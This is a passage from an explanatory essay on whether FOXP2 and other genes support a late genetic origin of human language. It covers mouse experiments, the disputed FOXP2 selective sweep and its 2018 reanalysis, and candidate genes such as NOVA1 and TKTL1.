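The edited mice provide better evidence. Damaging one copy of the gene weakens long-term depression in the striatum, and adding the human changes strengthens it. Reimers-Kipping and colleagues suggest that the changes may therefore have helped human ancestors learn mouth and face movements. This is plausible, but it would not be nearly enough to create speech. Zebra finches learn complicated songs without the change at position 303, so vocal learning does not depend on it, and mice with the change do not start to imitate sounds.

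A supporter of the late-mutation hypothesis could object that no single change would make a mouse talk, because mice lack nearly everything else that speech requires. The human changes might have been the last step in an ancestor who already had the rest, and the experiments cannot rule this out. Studying a person with the ancestral amino acids would test this directly, but Bornschein and colleagues found nobody with either of them among 125,642 people whose sequences were available.

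Even if the two changes were important, they would support some versions of the hypothesis more than others. Richard Klein suggested that a late change to the brain made rapid speech possible. A gene that helps people learn sequences of movements would fit that idea, if the date were right. It would give much less support to Berwick and Chomsky's view that the decisive mutation produced Merge, the ability to join words into nested phrases, and that speech came later. The mouse and bird experiments do not concern Merge.

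### FOXP2 and ordinary differences in language ability

Mutations that disable FOXP2 are rare, even among people with serious speech problems. Mueller and colleagues cite an estimate that these mutations account for about 2% of cases of severe dyspraxia in children, a disorder in coordinating the movements of speech. Common variants, which many healthy people carry, might still explain why some children are better with language than others.

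Mueller and colleagues tested 13 common variants spread across FOXP2 in 812 children from two American studies, whose spoken language ranged from very poor to excellent. They found no significant association between the variants and the children's language scores. The sample was large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a reasonably common variant that accounted for 2% of the differences between children. The largest estimated effect was 0.7%, which could easily have been due to chance. One variant seemed to matter in one of the American groups, but the trend was reversed in the other and in a third group of about 300 Australian children. A machine-learning program using all the variants together could not predict the scores either.

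Smaller studies have reported weak associations between common FOXP2 variants and language or reading, so these variants may have slight effects. Any such effects would explain only a tiny part of the differences in people's language ability.

None of this is evidence that the changes at 303 and 325 are unimportant. An allele that everybody has cannot explain differences between people, however much it matters. Having two legs, for example, is essential to how humans walk, but it does not explain why some people walk faster than others.

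## The claimed FOXP2 sweep and how it was retested

Experiments on mice can suggest what the two human changes in FOXP2 do, but not when people acquired them. For years many scientists believed that DNA from living people had provided the date. Enard, Przeworski and colleagues (2002), in *Molecular evolution of FOXP2, a gene involved in speech and language*, reported signs that a selective sweep at the gene had ended within the last 200,000 years. According to Scientific American, other researchers have cited the paper hundreds of times. FOXP2 became a textbook example of a sweep, according to Science News' *The ‘language gene’ didn’t give humans a big leg up in evolution*.

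Everybody has the two changes, so the team had to look for signs of a sweep in the neighbouring DNA, which a beneficial allele carries along as it spreads. Both changes lie in exon 7, one of the gene's coding stretches. Enard and colleagues sequenced 14,063 letters from the three introns, or non-coding stretches, before it. They sampled 20 people: seven from Africa, five from mainland Asia, four from Europe, three from Australia and Papua New Guinea, and one from South America.

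The 40 copies of the stretch in these 20 people differed at 47 sites. At 31 of those sites, one of the two versions appeared only once. To test whether chance could explain so many rare versions, the team calculated two statistics, Tajima's D (−2.20) and Fay and Wu's H (−12.24). Values that low would be unlikely in a randomly mating population of constant size without selection (p = 0.002 for D and 0.042 for H).

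### Tajima's D in numbers

Tajima's D compares two estimates of how much a stretch of DNA varies. The first, π, is the average number of differences between two chromosomes in the sample. The second starts from *S*, the number of sites that vary at all. Larger samples contain more variable sites, so geneticists divide *S* by a correction, a₁ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of chromosomes. Without selection, in a randomly mating population of constant size, the two estimates should agree on average. D is the gap between them divided by its standard deviation:

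D = (π − *S*/a₁) / √Var(π − *S*/a₁)

In a sample of 10 chromosomes with 10 variable sites, a₁ is 2.83, so *S*/a₁ is about 3.5 however common or rare the variants are. But π depends heavily on how common they are. Ten chromosomes make 45 pairs, and a variant found on only one chromosome creates a difference in nine of them, an average of 0.2 differences per pair. Ten such variants give a π of 2.0, which is below 3.5, and a D of about −1.9. A variant found on half the chromosomes creates a difference in 25 of the 45 pairs, so ten of those give a π of about 5.6 and a D of about +2.5.

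A sweep makes D negative because, near the beneficial allele, almost everyone's DNA descends from one recent carrier. Most of the remaining variants there are new mutations that haven't had time to spread to many people. A growing population also collects many rare new mutations, but across the whole genome. Enard and colleagues therefore compared FOXP2 with 313 other human genes, and only one had a lower D. This was a sensible check, but it was weakened because the figures for the other genes came from a different sample of people.

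Fay and Wu's H instead detects derived alleles that nearly everybody has. During a sweep, derived alleles near the beneficial one become very common, but recombination keeps a few ancestral alleles from disappearing. Chance usually eliminates those ancestral alleles soon afterward, so a strongly negative H, which indicates many nearly universal derived alleles, suggests that a sweep ended recently.

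### The effect of one diverse person

D can become negative without selection or population growth if the sample mixes people with different histories. For example, four people from a fairly uniform population might have four variable sites across their eight chromosomes. If one variant is on a single chromosome and each of the other three is on two, π and *S*/a₁ are both about 1.54, so D is about zero.

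Suppose a fifth person joins the sample. This person comes from a more diverse population and has ten variants that none of the others have, each on only one of their two chromosomes. The sample now has ten chromosomes and 14 variable sites, so *S*/a₁ rises to 4.9. But π rises only to 3.3, because most pairs of chromosomes do not include one from the fifth person. D falls to about −1.6, although nothing has happened to either population.

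The 2002 sample contained such a person. As Ptak, Enard and colleagues (2009) mention in *Linkage Disequilibrium Extends Across Putative Selected Sites in FOXP2*, one Nigerian among the 20 people carried 16 of the rare alleles, seven of them ancestral. If nobody else in the sample had those 16, leaving this person out would raise D from −2.20 to about −1.8 and H from −12.24 to slightly above zero. H would change much more because sites where 39 of 40 chromosomes have the derived allele count heavily in it, and leaving this person out would remove seven of them.

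This does not prove that the signal was false. When a sweep ends, a few people should still have an older version of the DNA, and the Nigerian could have been one of them. But Enard and colleagues had acknowledged that a worldwide sample might lower D, and their argument that it was very unlikely to produce such a low H depended on a single person.

### From a statistic to a date, and from the date to Klein

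To date the sweep, the team simulated a new beneficial allele spreading through a population with an effective size of 10,000. They tried selection coefficients of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005, and found that 0.01 fitted best. They also looked for the time since fixation that best reproduced the variation they observed. The best estimate was zero years, with an upper limit of about 6,000 generations, or 120,000 years at 20 years per generation. The human population has grown since then, which slows the loss of rare alleles, so they extended the limit to 200,000 years.

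They then wrote that this date was compatible with the idea that better spoken language had driven the expansion of modern humans, and cited a textbook by Richard Klein. The date seemed to supply the genetic evidence that Klein's case for a change around 50,000 years ago had lacked, although a range from zero to 200,000 years would have fitted a mutation 10,000 or 150,000 years ago just as well. Enard and colleagues also called the link between the two changes and fluent speech a speculation.

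### The same changes in Neanderthals

If the two changes had spread only within the last 200,000 years, Neanderthals should not have had them. Krause, Lalueza-Fox and colleagues (2007), in *The Derived FOXP2 Variant of Modern Humans Was Shared with Neandertals*, tested this with two bones from El Sidrón cave in northern Spain. They examined 22 Neanderthal bones and chose these two because 98–99% of the human-like mitochondrial DNA in them was of the Neanderthal type. Excavators had removed the bones under sterile conditions and frozen them immediately.

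Both Neanderthals had both changes. Laboratories in Barcelona and Lyon repeated the test on one of them and got the same result. Across all three laboratories, 13 separate attempts to read the first change in that individual all gave the derived allele. If he had carried one ancestral copy, a set of 13 attempts would have given only the derived allele about once in 8,000 times.

The DNA could have come from people who had handled the bones, so Krause and colleagues also tested places where Neanderthals and living people should differ. All 15 readings from the Y chromosome showed ancestral alleles that almost no living man has. The researchers also found that the Neanderthals mostly had the derived alleles common in people today in the neighbouring introns.

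Krause and colleagues considered three explanations. Interbreeding might have carried the changes from one group to the other, or both groups might have inherited them as variants that only some individuals had, which selection favoured only later, in modern humans. The team thought it more likely that the sweep began before the two populations separated, which they estimated happened 300,000–400,000 years ago.

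This explanation could barely be made to fit the date estimated from the DNA of living people. Enard and colleagues had assumed that human and chimpanzee DNA diverged five million years ago. Krause and colleagues used 6.5 million, which moved the latest possible end of the sweep back from 200,000 to 260,000 years ago. A sweep with a selection coefficient of 0.01 takes 50,000–80,000 years, so it could have begun some 310,000–340,000 years ago. The slower mutation rate that geneticists now favour does not settle whether the explanation fits, because it makes the sweep and the population split older by the same proportion.

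In Scientific American's *Cave Speak*, Krause said that FOXP2 gave no reason to think Neanderthals lacked language like ours, but added that many unknown genes must also be involved. His caution was justified, because the shared protein shows little more than that Neanderthals did not lack this one part of the biology behind language.

### Coop's case for a recent sweep

Graham Coop and colleagues replied in 2008 with *The Timing of Selection at the Human FOXP2 Gene*. They argued that an old sweep could not explain the variation in living people, because the rare ancestral alleles in the introns would have had to survive at low frequency for more than 300,000 years (abstract quoted in Khan, *FOXP2 & Neandertals; a reprise*, 2008). One of Coop's colleagues on the paper, Molly Przeworski, had also worked on the 2002 paper.

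By a rough calculation, an allele found on one chromosome in 40 in a well-mixed population with an effective size of 10,000 will usually disappear, on average after about 3,800 generations, or 110,000 years. Surviving three times as long is possible but unlikely. However, human populations in Africa had long been partly separate, and an allele that is rare worldwide can be common in one region and last far longer there.

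Coop's team also dated the sweep by a different method, counting the mutations that had built up in the region since. Ptak and colleagues cite the team's estimate that the sweep may have begun as recently as 42,000 years ago. To explain how Neanderthals could have the two changes, Coop and colleagues suggested a low rate of interbreeding, or contamination of the samples with modern human DNA. They argued that ruling out contamination might take further control experiments.

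In later sequencing, geneticists also found both changes in Neanderthals from Croatia and in Denisovans, as Hawks recounts in *The FoxP2 protein sequence from Neandertals and Denisovans is shared by many*. The same contamination is unlikely to have affected all of them.

Interbreeding deserves more attention than Krause's team could give it in 2007, when nobody had found evidence of it. Modern humans and Neanderthals did interbreed, and DNA moved in both directions. In *The evolutionary history of human spindle genes includes back-and-forth gene flow* (2022), Peyrégne, Kelso and colleagues found that some Neanderthals had two changes in KNL1, a gene involved in cell division, that geneticists had thought were unique to modern humans.

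So the route that Coop's team proposed was real, but it does not explain FOXP2 well. An allele that began to spread in modern humans 42,000 years ago could hardly have been present in both of the El Sidrón Neanderthals, whom Ptak and colleagues date to 43,000 years ago. The changes would also have had to reach the Denisovans, far to the east. Inheritance from a common ancestor explains why both groups had the changes, without requiring any migration.

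Hawks notes that Coop and colleagues mentioned another possible explanation, that the target of the sweep was some other variant near the two changes.

### A rare version that continues past exon 7

Ptak and colleagues found evidence for this in the DNA on the far side of exon 7. If the beneficial change was in exon 7, an old version of the introns could have survived the sweep only if recombination joined it to the changed exon 7, with the break between the two. From exon 7 onwards, the chromosome would then have had the same DNA as everyone else's. Someone with a rare old version of the DNA before exon 7 should therefore not have a matching old version after it.

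Ptak and colleagues sequenced 7,606 letters of DNA after exon 7 in the Nigerian and three other people. At five sites, the Nigerian had an ancestral allele that the others lacked. They then examined part of the region in 14 more Nigerians and found two main versions. One had the derived allele at all six sites they compared, on both sides of exon 7, and the other had the ancestral allele at all six. In simulations of a sweep centred on exon 7, such a perfect match almost never occurred.

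The researchers considered whether the match could be explained by gene conversion, in which a short piece of one chromosome overwrites the corresponding piece of the other. This might have inserted the beneficial change into an old version of the gene without altering the DNA on either side. But their simulations produced the observed pattern only when gene conversion was frequent around exon 7 and rare elsewhere.

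They concluded that the two amino-acid changes had probably spread before the split from Neanderthals, and that a later sweep had favoured an unknown variant further along the gene. They also considered the possibility that there had been no sweep, but thought it unlikely given the 2002 results. Four of the team's seven members, including Enard, had worked on the 2002 study, the Neanderthal study or both. Their new data fit the simpler possibility of no sweep equally well, since two old versions of a stretch of DNA both survive in Nigeria, as one would expect if no sweep had occurred.

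### A regulatory variant in intron 9

In *A recent evolutionary change affects a regulatory element in the human FOXP2 gene* (2013), Tomislav Maricic and colleagues looked for the unknown variant by comparing Neanderthal and Denisovan DNA with that of 50 living people. In the region that Coop's analysis pointed to, they found only one site where most people today have a derived allele that the archaic groups lacked.

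The change lies in an intron after exon 7, where a protein called POU3F2 can attach and affect how active FOXP2 is. POU3F2 is found only in the nervous system, which made the site an attractive candidate. In cultured human cells, POU3F2 attached less efficiently to the derived version than to the ancestral one. A late change in when or how strongly FOXP2 is active would have kept the main idea of 2002 viable, even though Neanderthals had the same FOXP2 protein.

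Maricic's team acknowledged the difficulty that about 10% of chromosomes in some African populations still have the ancestral allele. Roughly one person in a hundred in those populations should therefore have two copies of it, and the team proposed studying such people to see whether they differ from others. Hawks concluded that, at this site, Neanderthals are just like some living people.

*Q&A*, a 2017 review of the origins of language, nevertheless used changes in the regulation of FOXP2, together with archaeology, to argue that language arose after our ancestors separated from those of Neanderthals. The variant cannot support that conclusion, because many fluent speakers don't carry it.

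### The 2018 reanalysis

By then geneticists had sequenced thousands of complete genomes, but nobody had systematically repeated the original test. Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues did so in *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations* (2018), using two datasets. One consisted of 53 high-quality genomes from the Human Genome Diversity Panel, whose donors included San people from southern Africa, Mbuti from central Africa, Cambodians, Maya from Mexico and Yakut from Siberia. The other came from the 1000 Genomes Project and included larger samples from Africa, Europe, East Asia and the Americas.

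Their most important improvement was to judge whether FOXP2's D was low by comparing it with D elsewhere in the same people's genomes, rather than with zero or with genes sequenced in other people. They divided the rest of the genome into stretches as long as FOXP2, about 773,000 letters each, and calculated D for every stretch that contained genes. Population history affects all these stretches alike, whereas a sweep at FOXP2 should make that gene stand out. They counted a value as significant if it fell in an extreme 5% of the distribution.

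| Stretch of DNA | Everyone together | Africans only | Non-Africans only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diversity Panel** | | | |
| Average stretch | −0.760 | −0.425 | −0.164 |
| Whole FOXP2 gene | −1.305 (significant) | −0.573 | −0.657 |
| The three introns from 2002 | −1.858 | −1.229 | −1.279 |
| **1000 Genomes** | | | |
| Average stretch | −1.223 | −0.502 | −1.193 |
| Whole FOXP2 gene | −1.819 (significant) | −1.110 | −1.450 |
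| The three introns from 2002 | −2.152 | −1.180 | −2.215 (significant) |

When Atkinson and colleagues pooled everyone in the Diversity Panel, they reproduced the 2002 result, with a significant D of −1.305 for the whole gene. About three-quarters of those people were non-African, close to the 65% in the original sample. When they analysed Africans and non-Africans separately, D rose to −0.573 and about −0.66, and neither value was significant. The 1000 Genomes data showed the same pattern.

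A real sweep among the ancestors of all living people should have affected both groups, so it should not disappear when researchers separate them. But mixing the groups lowers D, as the fifth person did in the example. The ancestors of non-Africans went through a severe bottleneck, a period when the population was very small, which left their descendants genetically similar to one another. Adding a few Africans to a sample of non-Africans introduces many new variable sites but hardly changes the average difference between pairs.

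The averages in the table also show that comparing D with zero is misleading. They are all negative because human populations have grown. In the 1000 Genomes data, an ordinary stretch of the genome has a D of about −1.2 among non-Africans, and no sweep is needed to explain it.

Fay and Wu's H changed in a similar way. For the Diversity Panel, it was −2.993 overall, −0.571 among non-Africans and +5.983 among Africans, none of which was significant.

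### What family trees of the gene look like

The team also drew networks for the gene, so that it wasn't relying on a single number. Each point in a network is one version of the DNA, and the lines between points represent mutations. After a complete sweep, the network should look like a star, with one very common version in the middle and slightly altered copies around it.

The real networks did not show that pattern. They contained several major groups of versions, at least one of them found only in Africa, and San and Mbuti people had many versions quite different from the common one. Most non-Africans did have closely related versions, which is expected if a small group carried only part of Africa's variation to the rest of the world.

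A further test estimated when the copies of FOXP2 in seven African individuals last shared a common ancestor. A recent sweep would make this ancestor much younger than those for other parts of the genome. The estimate was 38,200, against 46,400 for another region of the same chromosome and 66,000 for a region of chromosome 6, with widely overlapping ranges. These figures are almost certainly in generations, although the paper gives them in years, which might make them seem to support Klein. In a population with the effective size that Atkinson and colleagues assumed, 15,000, the copies of an ordinary gene should have a common ancestor about 60,000 generations ago, or well over a million years.

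### The intron 9 variant in southern Africa

The case for Maricic's regulatory variant also failed in the wider sample. Atkinson and colleagues found the ancestral allele at a frequency of 43% among the ǂKhomani San of South Africa, 17% among San from Namibia and 7% among the Luhya of Kenya. The first two figures come from very few people. The ǂKhomani San sample had only seven, so 43% is six of 14 chromosomes, and the true frequency could easily be 25% or 60%.

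If the ancestral allele's frequency is near 43% among the ǂKhomani San, about 18% of them have two ancestral copies and no derived one. They speak as fluently as anyone else, so the derived allele isn't necessary for language. A sweep that gave all humans language should have left everyone with that allele. The exact frequency hardly matters to this argument.

The region around the variant is 2,251 letters long. Several of its sites have stayed the same in other mammals for so long that they must once have had a function, yet they vary among living people. The team found traces of RNA copied from the region in human brain tissue and in a line of brain tumour cells, but no sign that the region codes for part of a protein. They suggest that it was once an enhancer, a piece of regulatory DNA that raises the activity of a gene, and that it has lost its function in humans. If they are right, some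 regulation of FOXP2 changed recently, but with no apparent effect on language.

### Results that do not fit neatly

One value in the table still looks like evidence of a sweep. Among non-Africans in the 1000 Genomes data, D for the three original introns is −2.215, which is significant. The whole gene may be the wrong thing to measure, because a sweep affects only the DNA near the beneficial allele. Enard and colleagues had estimated that recombination in this part of the gene was about five times the genome-wide average, which would make the affected stretch even shorter. An average over 773,000 letters could hide it, so the three introns are a better place to look.

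But they give a significant result in only one of six comparisons. Six independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time, though this figure is only a guide because these tests overlap. The same introns were not significant in the non-Africans of the other dataset. When Atkinson and colleagues calculated D in short windows, they also found that it changed greatly between neighbouring parts of the gene, and they warn that combining three separate introns can have unpredictable effects.

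Even a real sweep here would not support the late-mutation hypothesis, because the low value appears in non-Africans but not in Africans, who also have full language. Such a sweep would be evidence of some local advantage after people left Africa.

The same objection applies to a study of the genes that FOXP2 controls. Ayub, Yngvadottir and colleagues (2013), in *FOXP2 targets show evidence of positive selection in European populations*, reasoned that if FOXP2 had changed recently, selection might have adjusted its target genes to match. They paired genes that the FOXP2 protein attaches to with similar control genes and compared the two lists using three statistics similar to Tajima's D. Matched controls are a good precaution because population history should affect both lists equally. But selection in Europeans cannot explain an ability that all populations share. The targets also include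 genes active in organs such as the lungs, so selection on them may have had nothing to do with speech.

### Late selection and older selection

The 2018 study removed the evidence for a recent sweep, but this does not quite show that no sweep occurred. For a selection coefficient of 0.01, Tajima's D works best on sweeps about 50,000 years old, and both D and H lose most of their power for sweeps older than about 90,000 years. The tests are therefore strong evidence against a sweep at Klein's date, but much weaker evidence against one 150,000 years ago.

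Ancient DNA shows that Neanderthals and Denisovans also had the two amino-acid changes. If all three groups inherited the changes from a common ancestor, they cannot have arisen 150,000 years ago. Another change in FOXP2 might have arisen then, but Maricic's team searched the most promising region and found only one candidate, which many southern Africans lack. Anyone who still argues for a late mutation in FOXP2 has to suppose that it lies in a part of the gene the team did not examine, or that interbreeding carried the amino-acid changes to both archaic groups.

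No reanalysis since 2018 seems to have restored the case for a recent sweep. Krause, whose team had once defended an older sweep, told Science News that FOXP2 "was not the one gene to rule them all." Brenna Henn, a geneticist who helped lead the 2018 study, said in UC Davis' *Study Challenges Role of Speech Gene in Evolution of Human Language* that including a more diverse set of people had produced a more accurate result.

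Atkinson and colleagues do not dispute that FOXP2 matters for speech. The evidence for its role comes from patients and experiments and does not depend on whether a sweep occurred.

They also left open whether selection had favoured the two changes earlier. To test this, they compared 53 human genomes with those of ten chimpanzees, using the McDonald–Kreitman test. It divides changes in a gene's coding DNA into those that alter the protein and those that do not. If selection has favoured changes to the protein, they should make up a larger share of the fixed differences between the species than of the variants within a species. The researchers found two protein-altering changes among 13 fixed differences, and six among 22 variants within a species. The result was far from significant (p = 0.68).

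They write that its negative sign would usually suggest positive selection, but the counts point the other way: 15% of the fixed differences alter the protein, compared with 27% of the variants. More importantly, the test could hardly have detected selection, because FOXP2 has changed too little. Even if none of the 22 variants had altered the protein, two of the 13 fixed differences doing so would not have been significant (p would have been about 0.13).

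The better evidence for old selection is still that the FOXP2 protein changed twice on the human line in the last five million years or so, but only once in the roughly 130 million years of evolution separating chimpanzees from mice. Enard and colleagues, who made this comparison, found that the rate of protein change was significantly higher on the human line than on the others (p < 0.001). They acknowledged that this could also mean the protein had become less constrained, so that harmless changes were no longer weeded out.

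Later findings make that second reading plausible for one of the two changes. Bornschein and colleagues found no effect in mice from the change at position 325. They note that birds also have this change, and that 26% of western gorillas have a different one only two positions away, so this part of the protein evidently tolerates some variation. The change at position 303 is a stronger candidate, since it affects the mouse brain and no other species is known to have it. But one change is much weaker statistical evidence than two. At a rate of one change per 130 million years, a protein has about a 4% chance of changing at least once in five million years, and humans have many proteins as stable as FOXP2.

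## Other candidate genes and searches across the whole genome

Geneticists thought they had found recent changes to the human mind in genes besides FOXP2. In 2005 Bruce Lahn's team at the University of Chicago made this claim about ASPM and microcephalin, two genes that brains need in order to grow to full size. The team found that one version of each gene had become common too quickly for chance to explain. It dated the microcephalin version to about 37,000 years ago, close to the appearance of art in Europe, and the ASPM version to only about 5,800 years ago.

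Neither version can be what gave humans language, since many people, particularly in Africa, have neither. Because people still differ in these genes, researchers could test whether the newer versions affect the mind. In 2007 Lahn's team and several others compared the IQ scores of about 2,400 people and found no evidence that the newer versions raised IQ. Another group had already found no link with brain size. The evidence that selection had favored the newer versions also weakened. Critics showed that population growth and migration could produce similar genetic patterns, and Fuli Yu and colleagues found that ASPM did not stand out from the rest of the genome. A similar comparison later failed to support the proposed sweep at FOXP2.

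According to *Across the Curious Parallel of Language and Species Evolution*, the linguists Dan Dediu and Robert Ladd found that tonal languages such as Chinese and Yoruba, in which pitch changes a word's meaning, are more common where people tend to have the ancestral versions of both genes. Even if this link is causal, it would concern which kind of language people speak, not whether they can speak.

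In March 2006, MacCallum and Hill wrote in *Being Positive about Selection* that the number of papers on selection was increasing rapidly and that, as journal editors, they found it difficult to decide what standards to apply.

### Changes that nearly all living people share

Geneticists now usually start with the whole genome instead of a gene chosen in advance. If a late mutation gave everyone language, every living person should have the derived allele. Neanderthals and Denisovans should have the ancestral allele, unless interbreeding passed the derived one to them. Researchers can list every position in the genome that fits this pattern.

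Such letters are rare because living people's copies of an ordinary gene trace back to a common ancestor more than a million years ago, long before the split from Neanderthals. Some people's copies are therefore closer to a Neanderthal's than to other living people's. For all modern humans to share a change that the archaic groups lacked, everyone must have inherited that stretch of DNA from a more recent ancestor, whether by chance or because of a sweep.

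*A catalog of single nucleotide changes distinguishing modern humans from archaic hominins* (Kuhlwilm and Boeckx, 2019) compared the genomes of two Neanderthals and a Denisovan with those of thousands of living people. The second column of the table includes the changes in the first.

| Type of change | In everyone sampled | In more than 90% of people |
|---|---|---|
| Any single letter | 12,027 | 136,435 |
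| Changes an amino acid in a protein | 42 | 647 |
| In a known or likely regulatory element | 1,952 | 20,971 |
| Affects a splice site, where cells cut and join RNA | 4 | 23 |

The 42 amino-acid changes are in just 36 genes. An earlier list contained 31,389 letters that seemed to be fixed, and the number fell mainly because larger databases included a few living people with the ancestral allele. The number can also fall when supposedly modern changes are found in Neanderthals. Kuhlwilm and Boeckx counted two fixed changes in CASC5, also called KNL1, and Peyrégne and colleagues later found supposedly modern changes in this gene in some Neanderthals. The choice of filters also affects the count. Twelve amino-acid changes from older lists are missing from the list of 42 only because of how the researchers processed the archaic genomes. A more recent list, which allows for a few exceptions among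 living people, has 61 amino-acid changes that are fixed or nearly so.

Most of the letters lie outside protein-coding DNA, where it is much harder to tell which ones do anything. Researchers tested the ones that might regulate genes by putting short pieces of DNA, in modern and archaic versions, into three types of cell related to the brain, the skeleton and early development. According to Stanford University's *Stanford study dives deeper into genetic differences between modern and archaic humans*, the two versions of 407 pieces differed in how active they made a gene. Genes that affect the voice box and the cerebellum seemed to be over-represented near these pieces. This is suggestive, but a piece of DNA in cultured cells may not behave as it does in its normal place in a developing child.

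### Scans for sweeps that everyone shares

Tajima's D misses most older sweeps, so geneticists need other methods for much of the period when a language allele might have spread. Peyrégne and colleagues used one in 2017, searching for long stretches of DNA where all living people are more closely related to each other than any of them is to a Neanderthal or Denisovan. An allele in a longer stretch probably spread faster.

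Kuhlwilm and Boeckx checked their 571 genes with common amino-acid changes against four scans for older sweeps, published between 2014 and 2017. Of these genes, 65 appeared in at least one scan, but only seven appeared in two and none in three. Chance alone would produce two or three such overlaps. The scans therefore seem to detect something real, but they overlap too little to justify trusting a gene just because it appears in one of them.

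Selection on one of the seven, NCOA6, is estimated to have occurred about 150,000 years ago, within the period that the late-mutation hypothesis requires. But researchers have linked NCOA6 mainly to the placenta and the age of puberty. The date also poses a problem if the ancestors of southern Africans had separated from other people by 240,000 years ago, because the allele would then have had to cross between the populations. Few of the other sweeps have firm dates. *Williams Syndrome, Human Self-Domestication, and Language Evolution* says it is unclear whether they happened early or late in our species' history.

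Interbreeding offers another way to find important differences. Neanderthal and Denisovan DNA is spread unevenly through the genomes of living people, and some long stretches, known as introgression deserts, have almost none. FOXP2 lies in a desert, and so do SLIT2 and ROBO2, two genes that guide growing nerve fibres. Natural selection may have removed archaic DNA from these stretches because it worked badly in modern humans. But a desert can contain many genes, and the archaic version of any of them might have been the harmful one.

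### NOVA1

NOVA1 has the best experimental support of the candidate genes that changed after the split from Neanderthals. Its protein attaches to RNA, the copy of a gene that a cell uses to make a protein, and influences which parts of that copy a nerve cell keeps. Nearly all living people have the amino acid valine at position 197 of the NOVA1 protein, while Neanderthals, Denisovans and most other mammals have isoleucine. Tajima, Vargas and colleagues edited mice to have the human version (*A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, 2025).

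The edited mice grew normally, and their protein attached to RNA as tightly as the unedited version. But cells in the midbrain cut and joined RNA differently at 720 places. The affected genes included four of the 22 that other researchers had linked to vocal behaviour, where chance alone would give fewer than one on average.

Tajima and colleagues then recorded pups calling for their mothers. The 41 edited pups made about 63 calls a minute and the 40 ordinary ones about 78, but this difference could easily be due to chance. However, the edited pups' simplest calls were quieter, and a larger share of their calls with jumps in pitch were high. When adult males courted females, the edited males' long simple calls were lower than those of ordinary males, and their highest calls with jumps varied more in pitch. Each group had only 13 males.

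These differences do not amount to a step towards speech. When the researchers played recordings of the two kinds of pup from opposite ends of a box, mothers showed no preference. Mouse calls are also largely innate, whereas children have to learn words. The humanised FOXP2 mice are another reason for caution, because the slight change in their pups' calls did not show up in adults.

The evidence that selection favoured the human version of NOVA1 is weak. The gene has a very low Tajima's D of −2.48, but Tajima and colleagues interpret this as a sign of purifying selection, which removes harmful mutations before they become common. One test designed to detect old sweeps gave p = 0.046, which they call only suggestive because they had tried several tests. Another test, which also used the archaic genomes, gave a selection coefficient of 0.00082 (p = 0.019).

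Even if that estimate is right, it fits a sudden change poorly. In a population of 10,000, an allele with so small an advantage takes roughly 10,000 generations, or 290,000 years, to go from one copy to fixation, even with the lucky start it needs to survive. Tajima and colleagues think the NOVA1 variant became common well before the ancestors of the San separated from other people, which they place about 200,000 years ago. The variant might have helped to shape human speech, but it probably spread too early and too slowly to fit the late-mutation hypothesis.

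The effects of the ancestral version in people are hard to check. Tajima and colleagues found it in six of 650,058 human sequences, all from anonymous donors. At that frequency, only about one person in 12 billion with unrelated parents would inherit it from both. One patient who lacks a copy of NOVA1 has delayed language, learning disabilities and hyperactivity. As with FOXP2, the effects of losing a copy do not show that the human change created language.

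Researchers have therefore turned to organoids, small clumps of brain-like tissue grown from human stem cells. One group found that organoids with the archaic NOVA1 had a different shape and electrical activity. Another group made the same change in different stem cells and did not find these effects. CARTA's *Neanderthalizing brain organoids* (2026), the abstract of a talk in February, again reports a difference, with organoids that have the archaic version maturing faster. Even if other laboratories confirm this, researchers would still have to connect the speed of maturation with language, which can't be observed in organoids.

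### TKTL1

TKTL1 is a candidate because it may affect how many nerve cells the brain makes. In 2022 Anneline Pinson, Wieland Huttner and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute in Dresden compared the modern human protein with the archaic one, which differs by one amino acid. When they added the modern version to the brains of mouse embryos, it increased the number of one type of progenitor cell that divides to make nerve cells, while the archaic version did not. Human organoids with the archaic version also had fewer of these progenitors. The researchers concluded that modern humans probably made more nerve cells in the frontal part of the cortex than Neanderthals did.

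The main objection, based on larger genetic databases, is that some people today have the supposedly Neanderthal version. The original comparison relied on genomes of people of European ancestry, but Tajima and colleagues cite a broader analysis that found this version in 0.03–0.2% of people, which would be between 2 million and 16 million people today. TKTL1 is on the X chromosome, and men have only one, so a man with this version has no modern copy to make up for it. If language depended on the modern version, these men should be unable to speak properly, but nobody has reported that they are.

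This does not refute the experiments, because the modern version might produce somewhat more nerve cells without being necessary for any human ability. But millions of people evidently do without it, so it is not the mutation that the hypothesis requires.

### CNTNAP2 and other genes linked to language disorders

Another approach is to take genes already linked to language problems and ask when they changed. CNTNAP2 is an obvious choice because the FOXP2 protein attaches to regulatory DNA in CNTNAP2's first intron, and mutations in CNTNAP2 can cause language impairment, autism, intellectual disability and epilepsy. St. George-Hyslop, Kivisild and Livesey (2022), in *The role of contactin-associated protein-like 2 in neurodevelopmental disease*, report that the gene's introns contain eight human accelerated regions (HARs), stretches of DNA that hardly changed in other mammals or primates but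 changed a great deal on the human line.

The protein itself has changed little. Six of its 1,331 amino acids differ between humans and chimpanzees. Only one differs between modern humans and both archaic groups, and a program that estimates the effects of mutations classes it as harmless. Kuhlwilm and Boeckx add that CNTNAP2 is one of the longest genes in the genome, so it will contain many modern changes simply because of its size. At 2.3 million letters, it should have around ten of the 12,027 fixed changes by chance.

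Mozzi, Forni and colleagues (2016), in *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language*, examined ten genes linked to language impairment or dyslexia. In KIAA0319, a dyslexia gene, they found seven places where selection seemed to have favoured changes on the human line, and concluded that Neanderthals and Denisovans already had these changes. They also found signs of later selection on non-coding DNA in FOXP2, CNTNAP2, ROBO1 and ROBO2. At 86.5% of the sites involved, the archaic genomes had only the ancestral allele.

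These later signals don't support a late change, although they seem to, because the method could not have detected the kind of allele the hypothesis requires. Mozzi and colleagues selected variants whose frequencies differed greatly between Yoruba, European and Chinese people. An allele that gave everybody language would now be equally common in all three groups.

Their results from other animals suggest that a gene's link to language or reading in humans is not enough to show why selection acted on it. They found signs of selection on FOXP2 in three lineages of birds that do not learn their songs, and on dyslexia genes in gorillas.

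### Language scores and the evolutionary age of DNA

Most of these studies look at one gene at a time. In *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2026) instead asked which periods of evolution produced the DNA that now affects language. They used records and DNA from 350 Iowa children who had taken 17 tests of language and other abilities between kindergarten and fourth grade. From the results they derived seven underlying abilities, the most important of which was general language ability. This depended mainly on how well a child could repeat spoken sentences.

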